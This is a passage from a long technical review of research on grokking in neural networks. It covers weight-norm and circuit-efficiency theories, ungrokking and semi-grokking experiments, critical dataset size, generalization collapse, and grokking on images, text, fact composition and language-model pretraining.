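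This shows that a low starting norm is not enough for fast generalization. It is weaker evidence about the norm during training, because Minegishi and colleagues matched the norms only at the start, and in the clamping experiment a network's norm soon drifted back after a single change. The sparse network also had an unusual advantage, because the researchers chose its connections using a network that had already solved the task. When they chose the connections before that network had generalized, the sparse network did not fully generalize.

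In another test, they started from a network that had memorized its training data and let training remove weights but not change the others. Test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs. They take this as evidence that finding the right structure is enough, but removing weights also reduces the norm, so the test does not separate structure from norm. Ordinary training with weight decay reached 100% in the same time. Combining weight removal with weight decay was faster at first, with 82% after 600 epochs compared with 53% for weight decay alone, but the difference had almost disappeared by epoch 1,000.

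Measurements on sparse parity show more directly that the total norm can hide changes within the network. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, tracked individual neurons and found that a small group came to determine the network's predictions when it grokked. The norm of these neurons began to grow rapidly just before the transition, while the neurons that had been active during memorization died out. The total norm can therefore rise, fall or stay the same as the network switches circuits, depending on which change is larger.

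### Which claims survive

A network does not have to reach a particular low norm before it can generalize. Truong and colleagues held MLPs at norms well above the usual one, and the MLPs still generalized. The L1 penalty also led to generalization while the norm rose. *Omnigrok* was right that the norm matters for the delay, but its Goldilocks zone is better understood as the range of norms that networks usually reach by the time they generalize.

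In networks without normalization trained on modular addition, changing the weight norm alone greatly changes the delay, so the norm is a cause of the timing and not only a by-product. This has not been shown for networks with layer normalization, where much of the total norm has little effect on the outputs, or for models trained under other penalties. For sparse parity, nobody has yet separated the effect of a high norm from that of weak weight decay.

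Weight decay is one of several pressures that can move a network from memorizing to generalizing, and some networks generalize without any explicit penalty. A rising norm in those networks does not by itself refute the circuit efficiency theory, which concerns the size of the logits relative to the norm. But Varma and colleagues measured that ratio only in networks trained with weight decay. To extend the theory to networks trained without it, someone would have to show that their training also favours the circuit with the larger logits for its norm, and does so fast enough to explain the delay.

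## Whether the predictions of ungrokking and semi-grokking held

Most of the evidence for the circuit efficiency theory concerns grokking itself, which Varma and colleagues already knew about when they built the theory. Their predictions of ungrokking and semi-grokking are a harder test because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported either behaviour.

### What the theory implied and what it allowed

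Both predictions depend on the critical dataset size. If a network that has learned the rule is trained further on a subset well below that size, weight decay should gradually return it to memorizing. In the earlier simplified example, where the critical size is 1,200, memorizing 600 examples takes 1,200 units of squared norm, while the generalizing circuit takes 2,400. If real networks kept the generalizing circuit no matter how long they trained on such a subset, the theory would be wrong.

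The theory is less closely tied to semi-grokking. Near the critical size, the theorem about competing circuits allows two outcomes. One circuit may dominate, in which case the network either groks or doesn't, or the circuits may coexist, in which case test accuracy rises late and only to a middling level. Varma and colleagues say that semi-grokking "is not strictly implied by our theory", although they count it among their four confirmed predictions.

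| Prediction | Status in the theory | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks lose generalization on far too little data | Implied | Test accuracy stays high |
| The loss has a sharp threshold | Implied | Accuracy declines gradually over a wide range of sizes |
| Final accuracy is the same for any weight decay above zero | Implied | The threshold moves with weight decay |
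| Networks near the critical size generalize partly | Allowed | None, since networks that generalize fully or not at all would also fit |

A sharp threshold doesn't rule out a mixture, because accuracy can jump even when the balance between the circuits changes gradually. Suppose the two circuits' logits add up to 9 in the simplified example. With 1,100 training examples, the inverse-cube rule puts the generalizing circuit's logit at 4.2 and the memorizing circuit's at 4.8. With 1,300 examples, these values are reversed, and every unseen example switches from wrong to right. Accuracy is middling only when the logits are so close that the generalizing circuit's is larger on some unseen examples and smaller on others. Semi-grokking should therefore occur only in a narrow range of dataset sizes.

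### Taking examples away

To test ungrokking, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, continued training them on a small subset, and measured their accuracy on the rest. They varied the subset's size and the strength of weight decay. The networks stayed accurate when the subset was large, but their test accuracy fell to nearly zero when it was below a certain size. The curves of test accuracy against subset size were almost the same for different weight decays.

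Strictly speaking, these networks had not grokked, because they were trained on the whole table and had no unseen sums to generalize to. This matters little for the theory, which is about the circuit a network ends up with, but it means the networks lost answers they had previously trained on.

A more detailed experiment near the threshold used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 sums, each about 25% larger than the last, with ten random seeds per size. Networks trained on the smallest subsets ended with poor test accuracy, while some trained on intermediate subsets reached middling accuracy. Among networks with similar weight norms, final accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of data. The threshold is therefore sharp on the scale of the whole addition table, but accuracy rises gradually as the subset grows from 3% to 12% of the table.

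Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and permutations, training each network for another 100,000 steps. Test accuracy often fell to nearly zero. The threshold was independent of weight decay for most of these tasks, and Varma and colleagues do not explain the exceptions. Weak weight decay shifts a network between circuits slowly, so some networks may still have been changing when training stopped. If so, the thresholds should converge in longer runs.

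Ungrokking is real and has the main properties that the theory implied. Even the risky prediction about weight decay held for addition and most of the other tasks. But all of this evidence comes from one research group, and nobody else appears to have published a replication in the three years since.

### How this differs from ordinary forgetting

Neural networks often lose an old ability when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *When Data Falls Short* reports that when a network that had grokked modular arithmetic with one modulus continued training on another, its accuracy on the original modulus dropped immediately. Learning the new sums changed weights that the old sums depended on, and no old examples remained in the training data to correct the errors.

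Varma and colleagues call ungrokking a special case of catastrophic forgetting, which is usually explained as new learning overwriting old learning. That explanation doesn't apply to ungrokking, because the researchers only remove examples, and the network already answers all the remaining ones correctly. It also gives no reason to expect a threshold in the amount of data, or the same final accuracy under strong and weak weight decay.

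### Partial generalization near the critical size

Semi-grokking was much harder to produce, because networks take extremely long to generalize near the critical size and that size varies with the random seed. Varma and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks on datasets slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size, using ten seeds for each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 sums. They expected a few networks to have an unusually inefficient generalizing circuit or an unusually efficient memorizing one, which would make the two circuits about equally efficient.

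At least six of the 200 networks showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training. One of them ended with 83% test accuracy, after several brief spikes that Varma and colleagues could not explain.

Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps and then generalized fully. Varma and colleagues illustrate this with a run on 1,532 sums, in which test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million steps and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the weight norm suddenly fell and accuracy rose to 100%. They suspect that the network had learned a more efficient generalizing circuit that took longer to form.

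These plateaus make the six clear cases less certain. A network that stays halfway for 10 million steps looks the same as one that has finished changing, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokking networks would have generalized fully with more training. The ungrokking runs are better evidence that a mixture can be stable. Some of those networks began with the full rule and fell to middling accuracy, so slow progress towards full generalization cannot explain where they ended.

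Varma and colleagues looked for semi-grokking only in modular addition. They regard the ungrokking results on other tasks as indirect support for semi-grokking, since the same balance between circuits should determine the outcome of both kinds of run.

Late and partial generalization does occur, but it is unclear whether it lasts. It is also weaker support for the theory than ungrokking, because its absence would not have refuted the theory.

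### One task with two critical sizes

Varma and colleagues found that a new network needed about 2,000 sums to reach a test accuracy of about 70%, while networks that had first trained on the whole table ended at the same accuracy with 800–1,000. Earlier training should not make this difference if the critical size is a fixed property of the task. The researchers concluded that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

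Training on the whole table may produce a more efficient generalizing circuit, which memorization then doesn't replace when the network is trained on smaller datasets. This is supported by the finding that networks that began with the rule always reached a lower training loss on the small datasets than networks trained from scratch, so the latter had not found the best available solution.

Limited training time may also have widened the gap between the two estimates, because some new networks may still have been improving when training stopped and some ungrokking networks may still have been getting worse.

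In either case, the theory can compare only the circuits that training has found, and it doesn't predict which circuits training will find. Between roughly 800 and 2,000 sums, the outcome depends on the network's earlier training.

### Whether other theories would have predicted the same

Varma and colleagues wrote that theirs was the only explanation they knew of that had made such surprising predictions and confirmed them. But Liu and colleagues' theories also include a minimum amount of data, and they found that the time to generalize rises rapidly near it even for images of handwritten digits. Varma and colleagues' more distinctive prediction is that a network loses a rule it has already learned.

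The MIT group's theory of how networks arrange numbers gives no reason to expect ungrokking. In that theory, training on too little data fails to move the numbers' points into place, but it doesn't move well-placed points out again. Varma and colleagues argue that the theory doesn't explain semi-grokking either, although a dataset that fixes the positions of only some numbers might well lead to partial accuracy. Kumar and colleagues' account explains why useful features develop late, but not why a network would lose them.

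Millidge's random walk theory also predicts ungrokking. With fewer training examples, many more settings of the weights fit the data, so a network that drifts among them should eventually leave the region that generalizes. But Varma and colleagues, like Nanda and colleagues, trained their networks without the sampling noise that would cause this drift.

The closest alternative is the theory in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, in which training eventually favours a large margin for a given weight norm. On a very small dataset, a memorizing solution may have the largest margin, in which case a network that had learned the rule should shift towards memorizing. In this theory, weight decay determines when the network changes solution but not which solution it reaches, so the theory could also have predicted that final accuracy doesn't depend on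 weight decay. However, nobody derived these predictions from it beforehand, and its theorems cover only large starting weights and weak weight decay.

Ungrokking is therefore good evidence that training eventually favours whichever solution produces larger logits relative to its parameter norm. It is weaker evidence for two separate circuits, because the margin theory explains it without them.

### Network size and the critical size

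Later work on the critical size has mostly studied networks trained from scratch. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of different sizes on 2,000 to 4,000 sums modulo 113. Networks that used 64 values to represent each symbol reached near-perfect test accuracy with 3,000 sums, while those using 32 values needed 4,000. The larger networks therefore had a smaller critical size, though this is a looser definition of critical size, based on test accuracy instead of equal efficiency.

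Huang and colleagues combined this finding with the fact that larger networks can memorize more. A very small network cannot memorize all 2,600 training sums, so learning part of the rule helps it reduce its training loss. A somewhat larger network can memorize them all, but 2,600 is below its critical size, so it doesn't generalize. An even larger network has a critical size below 2,600, so it does generalize. Test accuracy should therefore rise, fall and rise again as networks grow.

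The predicted dip appeared, and accuracy fell to zero for networks that used 24 to 40 values per symbol. With 4,000 or more sums, the dip disappeared. Huang and colleagues also predicted that a harder rule would deepen the dip. On (a + b)² modulo 113 with 3,000 examples, accuracy fell to zero at a size of 24, which had not happened for plain addition.

These results make the critical dataset size more useful, since it correctly predicted how accuracy changes with network size. But Huang and colleagues found by experiment that larger networks need less data. The efficiency theory doesn't imply this, because it doesn't specify how network size affects the two circuits.

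Huang and colleagues provide weaker support for the two new behaviours. They report semi-grokking over a range of about 1,000 training examples for every network size, but mostly as averages over 11 seeds, which would also be middling if half the networks generalized fully and the others not at all. They do show one training curve with several plateaus. They use the word ungrokking for networks trained from scratch that never generalize because they have too little data. They did not train a network until it generalized and then take examples away, so their results do not replicate the original experiment.

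### Counting individual runs

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, counted how many networks generalized. The networks had only 11,856 weights and learned arithmetic with moduli up to 10. On the rule ab + cd modulo 10, four of ten networks generalized when trained on 2,000 of the 10,000 possible inputs, and all ten did when trained on 3,000. Individual networks rarely ended up generalizing only partially.

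This supports a sharp threshold but suggests that semi-grokking is uncommon. The test of semi-grokking was limited, however, because Ootani trained each network for at most 1,500 passes through the data, and most runs had little of the delay between memorization and generalization that defines grokking.

*An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) also found that networks with the same training data can have different outcomes. Of 16 networks trained on the same 30% of the data, 11 passed 50% test accuracy within 40,000 epochs. All 11 did so after epoch 28,000, so the other five may just have needed more training.

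On addition modulo 10, Ootani found that 20% of networks generalized without weight decay, 27% at a weight decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1. These results don't necessarily contradict the prediction of Varma and colleagues, because it concerns where training finally ends, while Ootani measured which new networks succeeded within a limited time. At a weight decay of 1, the networks scored worse than guessing, so they had apparently failed to learn at all.

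Chance also played a large part. Ootani changed the number of processor threads from one to four, which affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so the rounding errors. This changed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds but did not detectably change the overall share that generalized. A single run near the threshold is therefore poor evidence, and some of the variation that Varma and colleagues attribute to efficiency could be such noise.

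The threshold for a new task is also hard to predict. In Ootani's experiments, it depended mainly on the number of possible answers, and tasks with more answers needed more data. But the squared rule that Huang and colleagues used seemed to need more data than addition, even though it has only 57 possible answers compared with 113 for addition.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, used a method from physics to test whether grokking is a sharp transition. A change such as freezing happens at a definite temperature in a large system but is blurred in a very small one, so physicists check whether the change becomes sharper as the system grows. Bi and colleagues treated the modulus as the size of the system. Their measurements on modular addition strongly favoured a true transition over a gradual change, but could not determine which type of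 transition it was. This supports a sharp boundary when networks learn the rule, but doesn't test whether they lose it equally sharply.

### Learning from a teacher with less data

*When Data Falls Short* reports grokking below the critical dataset size. The researchers used distillation, which trains a student network to match the output probabilities of a teacher network. The teacher had already grokked arithmetic modulo 113, and the student learned the same operation modulo 107. With 20% of the table as training data, the student generalized quickly, whereas a network trained without a teacher did not generalize within 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay.

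This doesn't contradict the efficiency theory. The paper puts the critical size at about 25% of the table, twice the estimate by Varma and colleagues. But 20% of the table modulo 107 is about 2,290 sums, well above their estimate of somewhat below 1,500 for a similar task. Ordinary training may therefore have failed because 30,000 iterations were too few. Some of the networks that Varma and colleagues trained on fewer sums generalized after millions of steps. The teacher's probabilities also contain information that the correct answers alone do not, so the student effectively had more data.

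### When generalization collapses on the same data

Networks can also lose generalization when their dataset stays the same. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained an MLP on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with starting weights eight times the standard size and no weight decay. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and had fallen to about 50% by 10 million steps, although training accuracy was still perfect. They call this anti-grokking. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy dipped only slightly and then stayed near its peak.

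Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, report a similar decline in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. They describe both collapses as a return to chance, but they measured smaller declines. Average test accuracy in modular addition fell from 97% to 68%, while guessing would give less than 1%.

The transformer's embedding used the same three key frequencies before and after the collapse, but their share of its total strength fell from 89% to 12%. Averaged over all inputs, however, the logits still favoured the right answer, and their waves at the key frequencies were much stronger than at the peak of accuracy. The generalizing circuit was apparently still working, but other parts of the network outweighed it on many individual sums.

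Prakash and Martin attribute the collapse to what they call correlation traps. To find them, they randomly shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any learned pattern, and check whether the shuffled matrix still acts unusually strongly in some direction. If it does, the matrix has a trap, probably because a few individual weights have become extremely large. Traps appeared in both networks as test accuracy fell. But a few also appeared in the image network with weight decay, whose accuracy hardly fell, so traps alone are not enough to cause a collapse.

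The Adam optimizer is another possible cause of the large weights, because it can take huge steps after a long period of tiny gradients. Training the same networks with plain gradient descent would help test this. Prakash and Martin listed other optimizers as future work in their first paper.

Ungrokking cannot explain these collapses, because the amount of data never changed. As Prakash and Martin point out, the efficiency theory assumes weight decay, so it makes no prediction about the image network trained without it. That network is more of a problem for Varma and colleagues' suggestion that gradient descent itself also favours the generalizing circuit. If it did, ten times more training should have preserved generalization, unless some other effect eventually became stronger.

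For modular addition, Prakash and Martin do not state the strength of weight decay, which is the crucial detail. A collapse without weight decay would again fall outside the theory, but one with ordinary weight decay, on a dataset well above the critical size, would contradict it. The semi-grokking experiments by Varma and colleagues provide some evidence against a collapse of the latter kind. They used weight decay, and at least one run lasted more than 30 million steps. Test loss rose late in that run for unknown reasons, but Varma and colleagues report no comparable collapse in accuracy.

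Truong and colleagues have proposed a further test. They expect anti-grokking to show hysteresis, meaning that a network's state depends on how it got there. If so, its spectral entropy should follow one path when training is lengthened and another when weight decay is lowered, with a sudden jump. Their runs ended after at most 50,000 steps, far too early to test this.

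## Whether the theories hold beyond algorithmic tasks

Almost all the evidence so far comes from arithmetic and permutations, where one exact rule gives every answer. Researchers have also reported grokking on images, text and molecules and in language models, but not all of them use the word in its original sense, in which a network fits its training set long before it generalizes. A result matters more for everyday machine learning if the settings were ordinary, and it supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it beforehand.

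### Images, reviews and molecules

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues looked for grokking on three kinds of real data, guided by their account of L-shaped training loss and U-shaped test loss. They first measured how both losses varied with the weight norm and the amount of data. With plenty of film reviews or molecules, the two loss curves had nearly the same shape, so a delay seemed impossible. With little data, a network with large weights could fit its training set and still do badly on the test set. This suggested that they could induce grokking by shrinking the training set and enlarging the starting weights.

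The image experiment used 1,000 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An MLP with enlarged starting weights fitted these images quickly, but its test accuracy improved much later.

For text, they trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, to judge whether IMDb film reviews were positive. With 1,000 reviews, starting weights six times the standard size and a weight decay of 1, the network fitted the training set within about 100 steps and began to generalize at around step 1,000. Its accuracy on unseen reviews rose less sharply than in arithmetic.

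The third task was to predict a property of small molecules from the QM9 database. With 200 training molecules and starting weights three times the standard size, the test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000.

None of the three networks grokked with standard starting weights. In the film review comparison, Liu and colleagues also removed weight decay, so they changed two things at once. The molecule comparison is cleaner because neither run had weight decay. But without weight decay, the theory has to rely on an implicit pressure towards small weights, which Liu and colleagues did not measure.

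These runs confirmed a prediction about how to induce grokking. The measured curves indicated which settings should produce a delay, and a delay appeared at those settings in three unrelated tasks with three types of network. But the runs don't show that the weight norm is the cause, because large starting weights also make a network lazy, and the theory of Kumar and colleagues predicts that laziness produces a delay.

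The runs used only 2% of the images and multiplied the starting weights, so they are weak evidence about ordinary training, which does neither. Liu and colleagues also explain why a late improvement can raise accuracy less on images than on algorithmic tasks. Good features raise accuracy from about 95% to 100% on MNIST, but from chance to 100% in modular addition.

The image network was also unusual because it trained on squared error, while classifiers usually train on cross-entropy. Switching to cross-entropy made the other settings even less typical. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that grokking on MNIST with cross-entropy required a dataset of only 200 images and starting weights 100 times the standard size. In that setup, the late improvement came entirely from the falling weight norm. Prieto and colleagues add that the cross-entropy version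 also causes softmax collapse, the rounding error that stops learning, unless the network has weight decay.

### Grokking while the norm rises

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, set out to show that a falling norm does not explain grokking on real data. The starting point was the MNIST experiment from *Omnigrok*, with 1,000 images and starting weights eight times the standard size. Golechha then subtracted a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights from the loss, which rewards the network for having larger weights:

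new loss = old loss − 0.0000000002 × (sum of squared weights)

Golechha found the strength of this reward by trial and error. With the reward, the weight norm kept increasing, and the network still generalized long after it had fitted its training images.

In Golechha's experiments, the weight norm rose on MNIST but fell on IMDb. Truong and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper as showing grokking with a rising norm on both datasets, even without weight decay. The paper's listed settings include a weight decay of 0.01, so the rising norm shows only that weight decay was too weak to shrink the weights. The paper also gives the loss function as cross-entropy in the text but squared error in the list of settings.

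The MNIST result is good evidence that a network can generalize without its norm falling, as in the clamping experiments on modular addition. Golechha goes further and concludes that the norm does not cause grokking, but the norm could still affect how long the delay lasts. The network also started with greatly enlarged weights, so the result is not evidence against the lazy training explanation.

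Golechha proposed three other progress measures:

- **Activation sparsity** is the share of neuron outputs that are close to zero. It levelled off just before the network began to generalize.
- **Absolute weight entropy** is −Σ |w| log |w|, summed over a layer's weights. It barely changed during overfitting and fell sharply with generalization.
- **Approximate local circuit complexity** measures how much the network's output probabilities change when a random 10% of a layer's weights are set to zero. A low value means that the answers are robust to such damage.

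All three measures moved in similar ways whether the norm rose or fell, so they track generalization more consistently than the norm does. The evidence consists of training curves, with no predictions for new runs and no reported correlation between each measure and test accuracy. The entropy measure also still depends on the size of the weights. It is 0.46 for two weights of 0.1 and 0.64 for two weights of 0.2, although the weight is spread equally in both cases.

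In another run, Golechha added 30% dropout, and the delay disappeared. Dropout is a common way to reduce overfitting, so its use may be one reason grokking is rarely seen in practice.

Truong and colleagues also describe a study of image classifiers by Rupa, which measured the norm of the signals just before the output layer instead of the norm of the weights. Late in training, a classifier's representations of images from the same class bunch together, and Rupa found that this happened at nearly the same signal norm under different training conditions. Rupa then changed the norm to 0.3 or 3 times its natural value and let training continue. The norm returned to its usual value, and the bunching took about as long as before. Changing the weight norm once had equally little effect in modular addition, so at least this result carries over to images. Neither study tested the effect of holding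 an image classifier's norm at an unusual value, the intervention that changed the delay in arithmetic.

### Late resistance to attacks

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, by Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), makes a much broader claim, but the claim depends on a different test. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Humayun and colleagues generated such examples from the test set throughout training and measured how often the network answered them correctly. They call a late rise in this accuracy delayed robustness.

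Humayun and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a common 18-layer image network, from standard starting weights on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly matched ordinary test accuracy after about 200,000. They saw similar delays in other image networks and in a 12-layer transformer trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. They used no weight decay for most of these networks.

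These networks' accuracy on unaltered test images rose early, and only later did they achieve a stricter kind of generalization, to inputs designed to cause errors. They did not go through a period of memorizing without generalizing, so grokking as Power and colleagues defined it did not occur.

Humayun and colleagues also left out batch normalization, a standard part of a ResNet that rescales the signals inside the network using averages over each batch of training examples. When they added it, delayed robustness disappeared or came much later.

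Humayun and colleagues' explanation concerns where the slope of a network's output changes. In a network with ReLU neurons, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs as long as the same neurons stay switched on. The space of possible inputs is divided into regions, with a boundary wherever a neuron switches on or off. To estimate how many boundaries lie near a training image, they moved a tiny distance from it in 25 directions and their opposites, and counted the neurons that switched. They call this count the local complexity.

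Local complexity usually fell at first, rose while the network was fitting its data, and then fell again. During the second fall, the boundaries moved away from the images and gathered where the network's answer changes from one class to another. Small changes to an image then affect the output more predictably, which makes the network harder to fool. The second fall always began before delayed generalization or delayed robustness. It also occurred in modular addition and in the version of MNIST with enlarged starting weights.

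Local complexity might therefore serve as an early warning that doesn't require knowledge of the task. But *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) points out that researchers must tune the measure for each type of network, and that its theory covers only networks with piecewise-linear neurons, such as ReLU. Humayun and colleagues did find similar curves with smoother neurons. They acknowledge that they cannot explain why the boundaries move so late.

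The earlier theories only partly fit these results. More training data brought robustness sooner, just as it shortens ordinary grokking. But weight decay sped up the movement of the boundaries at some strengths and slowed it at others, whereas stronger decay should have helped if the delay were the time needed to shrink the weights.

### Critical dataset sizes for text

In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the *Omnigrok* recipe to a one-layer transformer, with starting weights ten times the standard size, a weight decay of 0.01 and no dropout. On IMDb reviews, the network soon reached nearly 100% training accuracy, while its test accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. After about 350,000 steps, test accuracy jumped to about 87%.

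The result from Zhu and colleagues is the clearest case of grokking on natural text, and the network certainly fitted its training set before it generalized. The result also confirms that the recipe works for another type of network. But they chose the settings to slow learning down, and they describe the result as a slow version of how modern systems learn.

They proposed that every task has a critical dataset size. A network trained on about that much data generalizes late, and the delay disappears when the dataset is much larger. Modular addition followed this pattern. The network took about 3,500 steps to generalize with 2,000 training sums, but only about 500 with more data, which was close to the time it needed to memorize them.

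The text results were less clear-cut. On IMDb, networks trained on small shares of the data still reached about 67% accuracy, and accuracy rose gradually towards 80% as the share grew. Generalization still took about 400,000 steps beyond the supposed critical size, so extra data did not remove the delay. On business reviews from Yelp, Zhu and colleagues had to cut the dataset to 10% to produce a delay. This reduced accuracy by only about five percentage points, so there was no sharp threshold in that range.

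One would expect such gradual changes if learning part of the task already helps a network judge reviews. A network that has learned that "awful" signals a negative review gets some unseen reviews right, and each further word it learns helps a little more. Half of a modular addition circuit, by contrast, is much less useful. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest that language tasks need messier representations than arithmetic.

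They also found that larger networks needed more IMDb data to generalize well, whereas Huang and colleagues found that larger networks needed less data for modular addition. Both groups defined the critical dataset size by test accuracy rather than circuit efficiency, so neither result directly tests the theory of Varma and colleagues. The tenfold increase in starting weights may have affected large networks differently from small ones, but the results so far don't justify extending the relation between network size and critical dataset size from arithmetic to text.

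### Learning to combine two facts

A more demanding test is whether a network can combine facts it has learned separately. A network that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in" without writing down the step in between. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested this with invented facts, so they knew exactly what the network had seen.

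Wang and colleagues created 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random relations to other entities, or 40,000 basic facts in total. The network trained on all of these facts and on some of the two-step facts that follow from 95% of them. They tested it on the two-step facts they had left out. In the main run, the training data had 7.2 two-step facts for each basic fact in that 95%, or roughly 274,000 in all.

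The network was an eight-layer transformer with the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2, trained with a weight decay of 0.1. It reached 99% accuracy on the training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on new two-step facts had never exceeded 9.2%. After about 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on those facts was almost perfect. This meets the original definition of grokking, and it happened without enlarged starting weights. The data were still artificial, with no grammar or ambiguity and a separate symbol for every entity, so the task lies between arithmetic and language.

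#### How the circuit changed

Wang and colleagues investigated what changed inside the network by replacing one internal signal at a time with the signal from a different input and checking whether the answer changed. In the finished network, the lower layers look up the first fact to find the connecting entity (Michelle in the example), and the upper layers then look up the second fact.

The connecting entity was already present in the middle layer when the network had just fitted its training data, but its influence on the answer was small and grew greatly during grokking. The network had apparently memorized the answers to two-step questions and was slowly building the second lookup. As in modular addition, the circuit formed gradually while training accuracy stayed at its maximum.

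#### Efficiency measured in facts

Wang and colleagues explain the switch by circuit efficiency, using the number of facts a circuit must store as a rough substitute for its weight norm. Suppose there are A basic facts, and φ two-step training facts for each of them. The two circuits then need to store

memorizing circuit: A × (1 + φ) facts

generalizing circuit: at most 2 × A facts

The generalizing circuit needs up to two copies of each basic fact, one in the lower layers for the first lookup and one in the upper layers for the second. The memorizing circuit stores at least 4.1 times as many facts as the generalizing one at φ = 7.2 and at least 9.5 times as many at φ = 18, so the pressure to switch should be stronger at the higher ratio. The network did generalize sooner at higher φ, and at φ = 18 it reached 96.7% accuracy on new two-step facts before it had finished fitting the training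 data.

The number A cancels out of this comparison, so adding entities without changing φ should make no difference. Wang and colleagues found that adding entities didn't affect the delay, measured in passes through the data. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters rather than its size, and present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Varma and colleagues considered adding examples of a fixed task, which doesn't change how large the generalizing circuit's weights need to be. Adding entities enlarges the task, so the generalizing circuit also has more facts to store. In this experiment, each basic fact leads to about 19 possible two-step facts, so a φ of 7.2 means that the network saw about 38% of them, and a φ of 18 means about 95%. The ratio therefore plays much the same role as the share of the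 addition table in the earlier experiments. The result suggests that critical size should be stated as a share of the task when comparing tasks of different sizes.

This is the best support for the efficiency theory outside arithmetic. Stronger weight decay also shortened the delay, which both the efficiency theory and the weight norm theories imply. But Wang and colleagues applied the efficiency theory after they had seen the delay, and they did not measure the norm that either circuit needs to produce a given logit.

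#### Limits of the generalization

The network never learned to combine the remaining 5% of the basic facts, which it had seen only on their own, and its accuracy on these combinations was still zero after two million steps. Wang and colleagues explain that training does not push the network to store a fact in its upper layers if that fact never serves as the second step of a training question. The circuit therefore generalizes to new combinations of facts that were combined in training, but not to facts the network saw only on their own. Another network, trained to compare the attributes of two entities, also grokked and did generalize to facts it had seen only on their own.

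*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* questions how much the circuit explains. Its networks reuse the same weights in several layers, so a fact stored for the first lookup is also available for the second. The networks followed the same path on familiar kinds of questions before and after grokking, and under some conditions this path formed independently of high accuracy on unseen cases. Even a mature circuit was of limited use with newly added facts. Wang and colleagues may have seen the second lookup form late because their networks did not reuse weights in this way, so their explanation may not apply to every transformer that learns this task.

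### Delays during pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a large language model. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. It usually sees most of the text only once, so it has no small training set to fit perfectly and then revisit thousands of times. To look for grokking in pretraining, researchers have to redefine both what counts as fitting the training data and what counts as generalizing later.

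#### A large model with ten checkpoints

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten copies of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining. They took 10,000 training texts and 10,000 test questions from each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. Before testing each copy, they briefly trained it to follow instructions.

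They counted a text as memorized once its loss had fallen below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. They chose the threshold for each area so that 20–25% of the texts qualified before the last copy. For chemistry they tried thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 22% down to 14% for each correct token. By comparison, a network that has memorized modular addition gives its training answers a probability of almost 100%.

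Under Li and colleagues' measure, a text could count as memorized before the model had trained on it. They acknowledge this and note that earlier studies might have called such cases generalization. The measure therefore does not show that the model fitted its training data before it generalized.

In grokking as originally described, a model memorizes most of the data at one time, and most of its test answers improve together later. The researchers did not find this pattern for the model as a whole, but they report what they call local grokking. They grouped the training texts by when the model memorized them, and the test questions by when its answers became consistently correct. They paired groups with similar content and measured the delay between the two times. In four pairs from mathematics, the test group improved after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for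 texts memorized later.

The delay is therefore between paired groups, not within single examples. The grouping itself also creates some of the pattern. If all the questions in a group became reliably correct at step 400,000, the group's accuracy has to rise at about that step, even if the model improves smoothly overall. Li and colleagues also focused on texts memorized early, which makes the matching questions more likely to be learned later. Pairing the groups at random would show how much of the delay depends on their content.

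Their measurements of the model's interior avoid some of these problems. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each input to only a few of them. Li and colleagues recorded the sequence of experts that each text passed through. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the sequences became more similar for texts within the same area, but their similarity between mathematics and code showed no steady trend. This suggests that the model continued to find shared ways of processing related texts, much as Nanda and colleagues' network continued to build its circuit while its training curve was flat.

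The similarity of the sequences had an absolute correlation of at least 0.92 with test accuracy in every area, while training loss predicted it poorly. But each correlation is based on at most ten checkpoints of one model, and any quantity that changes steadily during training will correlate strongly with accuracy that also rises steadily.

#### Grammar in small models

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticize this work for testing the model only after further training and for defining grokking without a held-out set. They tried to recreate the split between training and test examples within pretraining. Their models were much smaller, with 35 to 130 million weights, and were trained for 2,000 steps on web text. The main results come from three runs of the 60-million-weight model.

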